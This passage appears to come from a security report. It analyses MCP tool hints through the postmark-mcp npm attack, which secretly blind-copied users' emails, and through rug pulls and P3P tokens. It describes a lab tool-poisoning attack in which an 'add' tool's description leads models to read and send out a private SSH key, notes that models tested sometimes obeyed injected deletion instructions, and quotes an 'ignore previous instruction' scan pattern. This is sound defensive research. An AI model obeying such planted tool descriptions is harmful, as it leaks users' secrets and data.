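The 15 working versions of postmark-mcp all came out within about two days, though Koi describes the tool as having become part of developers' daily routine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker uploaded the package on 15 September and released the first malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, from Snyk, another security company, gives the same upload date and lists version 1.0.18 on 17 September as the last release. The package was gone from npm by 25 September. Koi says the developer deleted it after Koi asked for an explanation.

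Two days is too short for a package to earn much of a reputation. Users more likely relied on Postmark's name, and perhaps on a version number that suggested regular maintenance. On npm, a package's name is weak evidence of who maintains it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differ only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers.

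Copied code wouldn't have looked odd either. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 28.3% of the 64,611 servers they collected were forks, copies or mirrors of other servers.

Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both can be right if nearly all the downloads came in one week, but then Koi's weekly figure wrongly implies steady use. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day by guessing that 20% of the downloads were in active use, which gives about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and it may include automated copies and people who downloaded the package more than once.

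Koi also says the attacker copied every email, but the code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published in full, adds the secret copy only in `sendEmail` and not in the other tool that sends mail, `sendEmailWithTemplate`.

### The hints on its tools

Two of the server's four tools send mail, one lists templates and one fetches delivery statistics. The code gives each tool a name, a list of arguments and a function to run, but no hints or even a description. Snyk found that the secret copy was essentially the only change since version 1.0.15, so the last harmless version presumably had no hints either.

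The attacker left the hints out and so made no false claim about `sendEmail`. Any host that applied MCP's cautious defaults in place of the missing hints did not loosen its restrictions on the tool.

If Postmark itself had labelled the tool accurately, it would have set `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` to false and `openWorldHint` to true. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sending an email as an example of when `openWorldHint` is true. Postmark could fairly have set `destructiveHint` to false.

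All four labels would still have been true after the attacker added the secret copy, because a tool that emails two people has the same labels as a tool that emails one. A reviewer could have correctly checked every label against the code and still passed version 1.0.16, though anyone reading the code closely should have noticed the extra recipient.

The attacker also had little to gain from lying in the risk hints. Marking `sendEmail` read-only would have removed the approval prompt in a host with Codex's present rule, but the user wanted the mail sent and would nearly always have approved it. The main gain would have been in unattended jobs, where Codex refuses any call that needs approval. But anyone glancing at the tool list could have seen that the label was wrong for a tool called `sendEmail`.

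### What an approval prompt would have shown

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to a client, and the host shows every argument in an approval prompt. The client's address, the subject and the text are all correct, so the user approves. The server then adds the attacker's address and passes the message to Postmark, which delivers it to both the client and the attacker. The server reports success to the agent.

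| Where someone might look | What they would find | Attacker's address? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool list | The name `sendEmail` and its arguments | No |
| An approval prompt with full arguments | The client's address, the subject and the text | No |
| The server's reply | A message ID, the client's address and the subject | No |
| The server's code | The line that adds the copy | Yes |
| Logs of sent mail | The blind copy | Yes |

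The address never appears in the prompt because it isn't an argument, so the model doesn't choose it and the host never receives it. The fuller prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested add the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps, but these wouldn't have helped because the agent did nothing wrong. Under the measure that Yao and colleagues used, which assumes an honest server, the prompt would have counted as protecting the user.

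It would also have been hard to stop postmark-mcp with network controls, which MCP's maintainers recommend as a defense against malicious servers. The server included the attacker's address as a blind-copy recipient in an ordinary request to Postmark, and Postmark's machines delivered the copy. A sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would not have prevented the theft. Snyk advised users to block outgoing traffic to the attacker's domain, but that probably wouldn't have stopped a copy that left from Postmark's network rather than the user's. A control at Postmark, such as an account rule against blind copies to unknown addresses, could have worked if Postmark offered one.

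The same trick would work with many other tools. An and colleagues classed 77,872 tools, 21% of those on the servers they could run, as sending data out, for example by uploading files, sending messages or posting to social media. A malicious author could add a second destination to most of these without changing anything the user sees, so users who approve sending the data must still trust the author not to send it elsewhere.

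### Changing a server after people trust it

Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists it among 38 threats to MCP and describes it as a change in a server's behaviour after an audit.

The change can reach users without any action from them. Many people start a local server with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. Li and Gao point out that if the user's settings ask for the "latest" version, npx fetches the newest release each time the server starts. With that setting, someone who tested version 1.0.15 on 16 September and restarted their editor two days later would have been running the malicious code. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes running the latest version as common practice and reports that users who did so unknowingly began leaking email.

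The tool names and arguments seem to have stayed the same after the update, and there were no hints to change. A host that compared the server before and after would therefore have found no difference, and a proxy that raises an alarm when labels change would not have raised one. The version number would not have helped either, because the server's code reports it to hosts as 1.0.0, although npm had reached 1.0.18.

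Users can protect themselves by pinning a package, which means staying on one version until they choose to update. Someone pinned to 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code but missed any later security fixes. *Same Name, Different Server* recommends that hosts record a fingerprint of each package's contents and tell the user if it changes. Shen and colleagues also suggest fingerprints, along with signatures that prove who published a package. A signature alone would have done little here, because the attacker controlled the npm package and could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as 1.0.15.

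Running only releases at least two weeks old would also have protected users, because the malicious version was available for about eight days. Koi says its automated system flagged that version, so the discovery didn't depend on someone running it early and noticing the problem.

Deleting the package didn't help people who had already installed it, since their copies kept sending mail to the attacker. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September and lists 1.0.16 as the first bad version. A host could check its installed servers against a database like this and warn the user, without any information from the server's author.

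Pinning doesn't work for a remote server, because the code runs on the publisher's machines. The user's application can at least detect a change in the server's address. *Same Name, Different Server* found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. Most were surely routine moves, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The study recommends asking users for consent again when the host changes, though that would miss a publisher who changed the code and kept the address.

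Someone other than the person who built a server's reputation may also change it. Li and Gao found 516 registry listings that pointed to GitHub account names their owners had deleted or given up, though some of these may be the same server listed on several registries. Anyone could register those names and put a new server at the old link for users to follow. They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted into public setup examples. Five still worked, and an attacker could use one of those to alter a developer's real server.

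### Attacks with and without a false hint

Other malicious servers have appeared since, and the ones that security companies describe in any detail didn't rely on false hints either. JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* describes three packages on PyPI, the main store of Python packages. Each opens a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the user's computer. Their author wrote in the description, in Chinese, that the server runs system commands and automatically connects to a given address when it starts. JFrog suggests the author may have declared this openly to make it look innocent.

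That connection opens before the agent has called any tool, so hints and approval prompts don't affect it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that installing and starting a local server runs its code with all of the user's permissions. An author who can do that doesn't need to get a tool call past a prompt. Running the server in a sandbox would limit this kind of attack much better than it would have limited postmark-mcp, because a network rule can block an unknown outside address.

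Sometimes the user doesn't choose the server. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, analyses npm packages whose names imitate those of popular packages such as claude-code. These packages steal passwords and keys, and also add a malicious tool server to coding assistants such as Cursor. A host that trusts every server in its settings would then trust any hints from that server too.

No documented attack seems to have depended on a false hint, though a thorough search might turn one up. Even if none exists, that's only weak evidence that false hints are harmless. Hardly any hosts use hints to decide whether to prompt, so a false one would usually gain an attacker very little. Investigators may also not check for false hints. Koi and The Hacker News don't mention hints in their accounts of postmark-mcp, and we can tell that the package had none only because Snyk printed the code.

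The clearest published example of an attack that a false hint could help is a laboratory one. Li and Gao wrote a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers and also takes a side note. Its description tells the model to read the user's private key, a secret file used to log in to other computers, and to put the contents in the note. When the user asks for 21 plus 21, the attack goes as follows:

1. The model reads the description and asks the host to open the key file, using the host's own file tool.
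2. The host returns the contents of the file to the model.
3. The model calls `add` with 21, 21 and the key.
4. The host sends all three to the attacker's server, which returns 42.

This kind of attack, in which a description leads the model to misuse the host's own tools, succeeded in all five trials on every host with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-4o it succeeded in between 20% and 80% of trials, depending on the host. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the attack may succeed less often on newer ones.

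Here, unlike with postmark-mcp, a prompt could expose the theft, because a user asked to approve a sum with a private key attached has good reason to refuse. If the attacker marked `add` as read-only, a host with Codex's rule would skip that prompt and send the key. This is an inference, since Li and Gao didn't test hints, and the host might still have asked before opening the key file. The read-only label might even be accurate, because adding two numbers changes nothing and the key leaks through the arguments.

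So a hint can help an attacker when the call would look wrong to someone who read it, but the attacker doesn't need a hint when the call looks exactly like what the user asked for, as it did with postmark-mcp.

### How rare malicious servers are

Nobody has a reliable count of malicious servers. Three large surveys come closest, but each looked for something narrower or something else.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in the summer of 2025 and checked tool descriptions on four of them. They searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction", built from lists of synonyms, and for markers meant to catch a model's attention. They found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about insecure servers. Four of the six on the registry mcp.so were demonstrations. The descriptions of the other two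 included instructions to use another tool by name, which could make a host accidentally call a tool from the wrong server.

This method catches an attacker who writes instructions to the model in fairly standard words. It would miss postmark-mcp because `sendEmail` had no description to search. Li and Gao also left npm out of this check, and they collected their data about two months before the attack.

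*Same Name, Different Server* scanned code from 14,353 servers in the official registry in August 2026 with a larger set of patterns. It found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. Statistically, that puts the true share below 0.027%, or about four servers, but only for instructions plain enough for the patterns to match. The other patterns cover weaknesses such as missing authentication or careless handling of passwords, and none covers a secretly added email recipient. The study also scanned code from GitHub, while people who used postmark-mcp ran code from npm, so a scan of the GitHub project with that name would have examined Postmark's clean version.

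An and colleagues got 37,288 servers running and tested them with eight security scanners. At least one scanner flagged 96.89% of the servers, but no server was flagged by all eight. Individual scanners flagged between 0.54% and 80.04% of the servers. Reviewers examined the alerts on 100 of the flagged servers and found that, on average, 45.53% of a scanner's alerts were real. On servers with publicly recorded vulnerabilities, the scanners caught an average of 24.17%.

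So the 96.89% doesn't measure danger, let alone malice. Even the real alerts mostly concern weaknesses that an attacker could exploit but an honest author can leave by accident. Several of the scanners read only tool descriptions and argument lists. An and colleagues put Snyk's Agent-Scan in that group. After the postmark-mcp attack, Snyk recommended scanning servers with its own software, though it acknowledged that this attack was in the code, not in text aimed at the model.

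| Survey | What it checked | Result | Why it would miss an attack like postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | Descriptions on four registries | 18 suspicious servers, mostly demonstrations | The harm was in the code |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | Code on GitHub for 14,353 servers | No hidden instructions | No pattern for a secret recipient, and npm code can differ from GitHub code |
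| An and colleagues | Eight scanners on 37,288 running servers | 96.89% flagged, under half of sampled alerts real | Many scanners don't read code |

Surveys of this kind also miss servers that appear and disappear between snapshots, such as postmark-mcp, which was on npm for about ten days. Companies that watch new packages every day see more of these servers. Xygeni (2026) reports more than 20 versions in a group of malicious packages called mcp-server-pg on a single day in July. But such counts are hard to turn into a rate, since one attacker can publish dozens of versions in an afternoon.

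Few malicious servers have been reported among tens of thousands, and their true share may well be far below the roughly 4% to 5% of tools that careless authors seem to mislabel as safe. But a user's risk also depends on which servers people install. The median server in the official registry has one GitHub star, so most servers probably have few users. Attackers can choose names that people already search for, as the postmark-mcp attacker did, and that package got 1,643 downloads in ten days.

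## P3P privacy tokens, an earlier self-declared label that browsers rewarded

Hardly any hosts act on tool hints today, so there is little direct evidence of how authors label their tools when a label benefits them. P3P, an older standard for websites, provides some indirect evidence. From 2001, websites declared their privacy practices in short codes, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used the codes to decide whether to accept the sites' cookies, which are small files that a website stores in the user's browser and gets back on later visits.

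The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published the final version of the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. Under this standard, a site could publish a full policy, a long file describing what data it collected and why. It could also send a compact policy with each cookie, which summarised the full policy in a string of three- and four-letter tokens.

### How Internet Explorer used the tokens

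Internet Explorer was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose site the user is visiting. It handled them like this:

1. The user opened a news site that carried an advertisement, and the browser requested the advertisement from the advertising company's server.
2. The server sent the advertisement, a cookie and, if the company had written one, a compact policy.
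3. The browser compared the tokens with the user's privacy setting. On the default setting, it refused a third-party cookie that had no compact policy. It also refused one whose tokens meant that the company used personal information without giving the user a choice.
4. Otherwise it stored the cookie without asking. The advertising company then got the cookie back from every other site that carried its advertisements, and could follow the user between them.

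A site's owner wrote its P3P label, and nobody compared the label with what the site did. The right label got a cookie past the browser's check, much as a read-only hint gets a tool past the prompt in Codex CLI. In *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification*, Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues (2006) forbade false statements but conceded that P3P had no technical means of making sites do what they declared. They left enforcement to laws and industry programmes.

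P3P also had a weak point that MCP's defaults avoid. Sites declared only what they did, so a missing token meant the site did not do that thing. A site lost its third-party cookies if it had no compact policy, but a nearly empty policy was in effect a promise to collect almost nothing.

The filter had many site owners scrambling to write policies within two months of the browser's release, when it had only 8% of the market, eWeek's *IE* (2001) reported. Some companies found that they counted as third parties on their own sites because they served part of a page from a second address. *The importance of P3P and a Compact Privacy Policy*, a post for web developers, warned of support calls from users who could not log in. The browser also showed an icon whenever it blocked a cookie, which companies did not want their customers to see.

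### What the 2010 study found

In August 2010, Leon, Cranor and colleagues tested how well the tokens worked (*Token Attempt*, 2010). They started with 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the records of Privacy Finder, a search engine that displayed P3P information, and the rest from lists of popular sites, advertising companies and sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal. Their program visited each address and found compact policies at 33,139 of them. The sample was large but not random.

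The program checked compact policies for three faults visible in the text: nonexistent tokens, missing required tokens, and contradictory tokens. It could not check whether a policy was true. It found at least one of these faults in 11,176 compact policies, or 33.7%. Counting each domain once for each different policy lowers the figure to 23.7%, because some companies repeated a mistake across many sites. Six domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies, and the web host tripod.com alone for 23%.

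Internet Explorer performed none of these checks. It looked only for combinations of tokens that it treated as unacceptable, and ignored any token it didn't recognise. On the default setting, it would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies and all but 118 of the 21,963 without a detectable fault. Nearly any compact policy would therefore pass, and the filter mostly stopped sites that sent none.

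Sites put much less effort into the part of P3P that Internet Explorer didn't reward. The standard required a full policy behind every compact one, but only 21% of the sites had a full policy.

### Careless mistakes

Some of the errors were plainly accidents. People wrote `OPT` for `OTP` and `TIA` for `TAI`, or used `CUS`, apparently left over from an early draft of the standard. Another 5,295 sites wrote `CURa` where the standard allows only `CUR`. The extra letter doesn't change the meaning, and Leon and colleagues left these sites out of their count of errors.

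Contradictions could also be honest mistakes. Some sites declared that they kept no data that could identify a person but also that they collected email addresses, perhaps because their owners didn't think an email address identified anyone. Of the sites with this kind of contradiction, 35% had a full policy, compared with 10% of all faulty sites, which suggests that many owners of these contradictory sites were trying to follow the standard.

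These errors fit the usual picture of a careless author, whose mistakes don't depend on what the browser does with them.

### Tokens copied to make cookies work

Leon and colleagues also found large numbers of identical policies, and traced the most common ones to published advice. Microsoft's support site recommended `CAO PSA OUR` to developers whose pages lost track of users when one site appeared in a frame inside another. These tokens mean that users can see some of the information held about them, that the site analyses data without linking it to a named person, and that only the site and its agents receive the data. The policy is invalid because it lacks tokens for what the site collects and how long it keeps the data. It appeared 2,756 times, about a quarter of the faulty policies.

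A second policy, with 11 tokens, appeared 4,360 times. It came from a post on the publisher O'Reilly's blog, whose author promised that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting." The program found nothing wrong with it, though one token means that the site keeps data only as long as it needs to and another means that it may keep data indefinitely. Both could be true only if they applied to different data.

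To check whether this second policy was true, Leon and colleagues looked for written privacy policies on 30 sites that used it. They found none for 15 of the sites, and the other 15 sites' written policies did not match the tokens. If all 4,360 were untrue, the share of bad compact policies would rise from 34% to 47%. Thirty sites are too few to establish that all 4,360 were, and 14 of the 30 came from the domains that used the policy most.

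The 30 sites included Harvard's economics department, a page on the US House of Representatives' domain and the home page of the publishing software Joomla. Their owners were self-interested authors who wanted a working page and used the label that gave them one. They are hard to describe as malicious, and they weren't careless in the usual sense either, because their error existed only to satisfy Internet Explorer and always favoured "accept".

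Copying a policy proves little about what a person knew. Someone who found `CAO PSA OUR` on Microsoft's support site may have taken it for a technical fix without realising it was a statement about privacy. Many also had no need to mislead anyone, since an accurate policy for a simple login cookie would probably have passed the browser's check. But copying a policy took a minute, while writing one meant filling in a questionnaire or, as Microsoft advised in *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), consulting the site's lawyers.

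The two copied policies make up 21% of all the compact policies in the study. That figure counts web addresses, and surely fewer people made the choice, since one administrator can run hundreds of sites. It also leaves out other copied policies, such as one that Leon and colleagues traced to another blog and found 300 times. *Internet Explorer P3P header issue*, a help page from the software company Pega, still tells customers whose pages won't display to send the single token `ALL`. In P3P that token means users can see everything the site holds about them, and Pega can't know whether that is true of its customers' sites.

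One answer on a question-and-answer site for programmers gave better advice. It warned that a false policy amounted to lying to users and told readers to make their tokens match what their site did. Leon and colleagues never found the answer's example policy in their data and concluded that the warning had worked, but perhaps few people used the answer at all.

### Deliberate evasion

Neither of the copied policies appeared on any of the 100 most visited sites. The companies behind those sites wrote their own, and 21 of the 48 policies had faults. Amazon sent the single token `AMZN`, which doesn't exist. Facebook sent `HONK` in 2009 and, by 2010, `DSP LAW`, which covers how it would settle disputes but nothing about data. Leon and colleagues concluded that both companies were probably using the policy only to get past the browser's filter.

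These companies fitted the label to the browser's rule, as a malicious author would. But they were among the best-known companies on the web, and they sent their nonsense tokens openly. A rule that accepted labels from reputable companies would have accepted theirs.

The study does not count deliberate evaders, because a program cannot tell a made-up token from a typing error. Among the 50 most visited sites, 11 had faulty policies, and only three of those policies (from Facebook, Amazon and Amazon's film database IMDb) contained nothing useful. Several of the others belonged to Microsoft and look like honest attempts that went wrong.

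### Google's text and the end of the standard

In February 2012, days after reports that Google had got round privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, Microsoft accused Google of doing the same in Internet Explorer. Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* asked Google to commit to honouring P3P. Google had sent its cookies with English text in place of P3P tokens, beginning "This is not a P3P policy!" and followed by a link to an explanation. The browser ignored the words because it didn't recognise any of them as tokens. It found nothing unacceptable, so it treated the text as a promise not to use the cookie for any purpose and stored the cookie.

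The 2010 study detected no faults in the policy sent by Google's main site, so this text probably came later or from Google's other services. Cubrilovic, a blogger who examined the dispute, argued that Facebook should have to meet the same standard. The UK's privacy regulator asked Google to explain its system, according to Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies*.

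Rachel Whetstone, Google's head of communications, called P3P a "self-declaration" protocol in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting* and said that sites couldn't comply with it while offering newer features such as signing in with a Google account. She cited the 11,176 faulty sites as evidence that the system no longer worked, and pointed out that Microsoft's support page had recommended an invalid policy.

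Whetstone's facts were mostly right, though the support page accounts for about a quarter of the faulty policies. But if an accurate policy would have made the browser refuse the cookie, Google could have sent one and given up the feature, as users' settings required. Whetstone also mentioned that Google's advertising cookies from DoubleClick did comply, so a filter meant to limit tracking accepted those cookies and interfered with a sign-in button.

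Thousands of ordinary sites had copied their P3P policies to fix a broken page, and a large company could then cite those sites as proof that nobody took the label seriously. This may have been the worst effect of the self-interested authors. The false tokens on a single university's site did almost no harm, but false tokens across thousands of sites made an evader's tokens look normal.

Microsoft added a stricter check to Internet Explorer 10 and 11 that rejected any policy containing an undefined token. The check was off by default, according to ITPro Today's *Should I turn on Internet Explorer's 'Enable Strict P3P Validation' option?*. The table applies Microsoft's description of the check to the policies from 2010.

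| Compact policy | Sites that sent it | Likely reason | Result under the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any whose only fault was `CURa` | 5,295 | Careless slip, harmless | Rejected |
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 | Copied from Microsoft | Accepted |
| The 11 tokens from the O'Reilly blog | 4,360 | Copied from a post | Accepted |
| `AMZN` | Amazon | Evasion | Rejected |
| `DSP LAW` | Facebook | Evasion | Accepted |

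So a check on form would have penalized thousands of careless but harmless sites and passed both copied policies. Leon and colleagues expected that a browser that checked for errors would push companies to correct them, but thought that errors that are harder for a program to detect might then become more common.

The group developing P3P stopped work on version 1.1 in 2006 because too few browser makers and other implementers supported it. By 2013, according to Microsoft, no mainstream browser besides its own used P3P. The W3C formally retired the standard on 30 August 2018.

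### Where tool hints differ

P3P suggests that when a host rewards a label, many ordinary authors will write whatever earns the reward, even if it is false. Tool hints differ from P3P tokens in several ways that could weaken the comparison.

MCP's defaults are better than P3P's. A host that applies them treats a missing hint as a warning, and a hint can only be true or false, so an author can't send the equivalent of `HONK`. Authors therefore can't use the method that Amazon and Google used, unless a host ignores the defaults, as Codex did for a time in 2026. They can still make false statements in the correct format, and `readOnlyHint: true` is much easier to paste than 11 P3P tokens.

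Honest labelling is also easier with tool hints than it was with P3P, which had dozens of tokens and could take a lawyer to use properly. An author can fill in four yes/no hints in a few minutes, and for a tool that only reads, the true answer also avoids a prompt. Fewer tool authors should therefore copy a label just to save effort. Authors whose tools do change things still have a reason to mislabel them, because the true answer triggers a prompt.

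Tool authors are under less pressure to mislabel than website owners were. Internet Explorer blocked cookies automatically, which broke pages, but a host can ask the user, who can click "allow" and keep the tool working. When nobody is there to answer, Codex refuses the call and the tool fails, much as the login pages did. As more people run agents unattended, more tool authors will face the pressure that led web developers to look for ways to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies.

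Internet Explorer was the only major browser that rewarded the tokens, so sites had one rule to satisfy. Tool authors face many hosts, few of which use hints to decide whether to prompt the user, and this probably keeps false labels rare for now. That may not last, because sites began rushing out policies when the new version of Internet Explorer had 8% of the market, so one popular host that relies on hints could be enough to make false labels common.

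Directory review is the other safeguard, and P3P had something similar in TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. Of the 391 TRUSTe sites with compact policies, 134 (34.3%) had faults, almost the same rate as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues inferred that TRUSTe didn't review the tokens before granting its seal. A tool directory can do better if its reviewers test the tools, whereas a website uses its visitors' data out of sight on its own servers. But TRUSTe could have found most of these faults by running a simple program over one line of each site's response.

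## What the cases share, where they differ, and when honouring a hint pays

In every case so far, nobody checked the label first, and the person who wrote it seldom faced consequences for getting it wrong. The table compares all the cases except the 2025 dispute, which was about a rule rather than a particular label. Its first row combines the code surveys with the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues found labelled as safe.

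| Case | Who wrote the label | Why it was false or missing | Who gained | Would a prompt have helped? | Would errors change if hosts rewarded the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled tools in the surveys | Mostly honest developers | They copied a template or forgot a side effect | Nobody | Yes for a deletion, no for a hidden upload | Fewer blanks, about as many slips |
| Taylor's tools for reading DEV Community | An honest developer | He didn't know about hints | Nobody | No, the tools were harmless | Yes, for the better |
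| Glean's `run_tool` | A developer at the company | To spare users a second question | Glean and its users | The server already asked | Yes, for the worse |
| Copied P3P tokens | Owners of ordinary websites | To make a page work | The sites | Probably not, since users can't see what a site does with data | Yes, for the worse |
| `AMZN`, `DSP LAW` and Google's text | Large companies | To pass the browser's filter | The companies | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, for the worse |
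| postmark-mcp | A thief who reused Postmark's code | Left blank, though accurate hints would have stayed true | The thief | No | Hardly |
| The `add` tool that asks for a private key | Researchers playing the attacker | They set no hints, and "read-only" might even have been true | The attacker | Yes, if the user read the arguments | Yes, for the worse |

Authors who mean no harm can still make errors that follow a reward. Glean's developer and the owners of thousands of websites wrote labels to suit the software that read them, and none of them was attacking anybody. The thief behind postmark-mcp, by contrast, had no use for a false hint. So to judge whether a label is reliable, a host has to ask what the author gets for it as well as whether the author is malicious.

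For most real labels, nobody could say why the label was false. Trofimov and Novikov conclude from their census that a hint's presence "says little about whether it was chosen." Even without the largest publisher's tools, 26.0% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that has no effect because their authors had also marked them read-only.

Whether a label is right can also depend on where the server runs. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine, depending on the deployment. An author who sets `openWorldHint` to false with a company network in mind has made no mistake, but the label could mislead a host on somebody's laptop.

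### Random faults and opponents

Engineers distinguished accidental from malicious failures long before tool hints existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham compare designing for a network that an attacker controls to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment." They call the ordinary job, where things merely go wrong, programming Murphy's computer. Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, uses the same name for writing programs that must work despite random errors.

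One of their examples is a British bank that wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's main computers were busy. A criminal with card-writing equipment changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's and withdrew money with his own PIN. The encryption was fine, but nothing tied the PIN to the account. Wear would almost never produce such a card, because it would have to turn one valid account number into another and leave everything else intact. If the bank had estimated the danger from how often cards failed by accident, it would have found practically none.

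Careless authors give false hints at about the same rate whatever hosts do with them. Malicious authors, however, could go from mislabelling almost none of their tools to mislabelling nearly all of them once a popular host skips prompts because of hints.

This makes past rates a poor guide. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked most likely never happen. Something similar could happen if a host dropped its prompts because a survey had found no malicious read-only labels, since dropping the prompts would give attackers their first good reason to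 write such labels.

Attackers can also exploit a careless author's mistakes. According to Anderson and Needham, surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that the great majority of security failures came from people taking advantage of design and management blunders. A careless hint can be such a blunder. Suppose an honest author marks `delete_file` read-only by mistake, and a stranger plants an instruction to delete the user's tax records in a web page that the agent reads. If the model obeys, as most of the models Yao and colleagues tested sometimes did, a host that honours the false hint will delete the records without asking. The harm from careless hints therefore depends on who finds them, even though the share that are false may stay fixed.

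### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a host can reach 10,000 tools from honest authors, and 2,000 of the tools are destructive. The authors have mistakenly labelled 5% of the destructive tools safe and correctly labelled 60% of the harmless ones safe. That gives 100 destructive tools and 4,800 harmless ones with a safe label.

Now add five malicious tools. Their authors know that hosts skip prompts for tools labelled safe, so all five have the label.

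| | All tools | Tools labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tools | 10,000 | 4,900 |
| Destructive tools among the honest ones | 2,000 (20%) | 100 (2%) |
| Malicious tools | 5 (1 in 2,001) | 5 (1 in 981) |

The same label cuts the risk of an honest but destructive tool tenfold and doubles the risk of a malicious one. The hint is excellent evidence about honest authors, but testing only their tools would overstate its value for tools from unknown authors.

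Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If t means that a party is trustworthy and s that it has the label, the label should raise a reader's trust only when

P(s | t) > P(s | not t)

A label is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy parties get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In the example, honest authors' harmless tools get the safe label 60% of the time and their destructive tools 5% of the time, so the label is good evidence that an honest author's tool is harmless. But malicious authors' tools get it every time, compared with 49% of the time for honest authors' tools, so the label is also mild evidence that the author is malicious.

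The size of the second effect depends on how many honest authors fill in their hints. Only 17.4% of the harmless tools that Yao and colleagues examined had a safe label. At that rate, the example would have 1,492 honest tools labelled safe, and 1 in 299 tools with that label would be malicious, nearly seven times the rate among all tools. When honest authors leave their hints blank, the remaining tools labelled safe are slightly more likely to be malicious.

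Edelman found a real label that worked this way. He compared the sites that TRUSTe had certified with about half a million popular websites, using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor to identify untrustworthy sites, such as those that sent floods of email or bundled unwanted software. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 (5.4%) failed, against 2.5% of the uncertified ones. Certified sites were therefore roughly twice as likely to be untrustworthy, which is about how much the safe label raises the chance of malice in the invented example.

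The finding has weaknesses. TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid everything that SiteAdvisor tested for, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Still, a stricter programme run by the Better Business Bureau did better, with three bad sites among 287, though three is too few to be sure of the difference. Its evaluators checked applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports.

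The quality of TRUSTe's list also declined. In January 1998 none of its 28 members was untrustworthy, compared with 3.41% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It fits his explanation that good companies gave the seal its reputation and worse ones then joined to benefit from it.

Attackers can make a label less useful much faster than that. The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the connection is encrypted, but people learned to read it as a sign of an honest site. TechSpot's *More phishing websites are using HTTPS to appear legitimate* reports that at the end of 2016, 45% of the pages Firefox users loaded were encrypted, compared with fewer than 3% of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. About a year later, the figures were 65% and 24%. The padlock had been at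 least 15 times as common on ordinary pages as on phishing sites, and was now less than three times as common. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts page loads and the other counts sites.

Krebs on Security (2018) reported that 49% of phishing sites had the padlock by the third quarter of 2018. TechSpot's *Half of all phishing sites display the padlock* attributes the rise partly to Google's Chrome browser, which was marking unencrypted sites "Not Secure". The padlocks were accurate, since the connections were encrypted. But Chrome's warning penalised sites without one, so criminals adopted encryption as other site owners did.

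### When to skip a prompt

Shares of tools don't settle whether a host should ask before a particular call. That also depends on what a prompt costs, how much harm it prevents and how often. Seven quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- c is the cost of one prompt to the user, in time and attention.
- e is the chance that a call does accidental harm, and h is the size of that harm.
- q is the chance that a call does malicious harm, and H is the size of that harm.
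- r1 and r2 are the chances that a prompt would stop the accidental harm and the malicious harm.

If the host skips the prompt, the user can expect to lose e·h + q·H per call. If the host asks, the user pays c and still loses whatever gets past the prompt, which is (1 − r1)·e·h + (1 − r2)·q·H. Skipping is cheaper when

c > r1·e·h + r2·q·H

The right-hand side is the harm that the prompt would have prevented. Solving for q gives the highest rate of malicious harm at which skipping still pays:

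break-even q = (c − r1·e·h) / (r2·H)

Suppose a prompt costs 5 cents (six seconds of somebody's time at $30 an hour), an accident costs $20, and a prompt stops half of all accidents. These values are invented. In the earlier example, 2% of the tools labelled safe are destructive. If one call in twenty to such a tool destroys something the user wanted, e is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, and the prompt prevents one cent of accidental harm per call.

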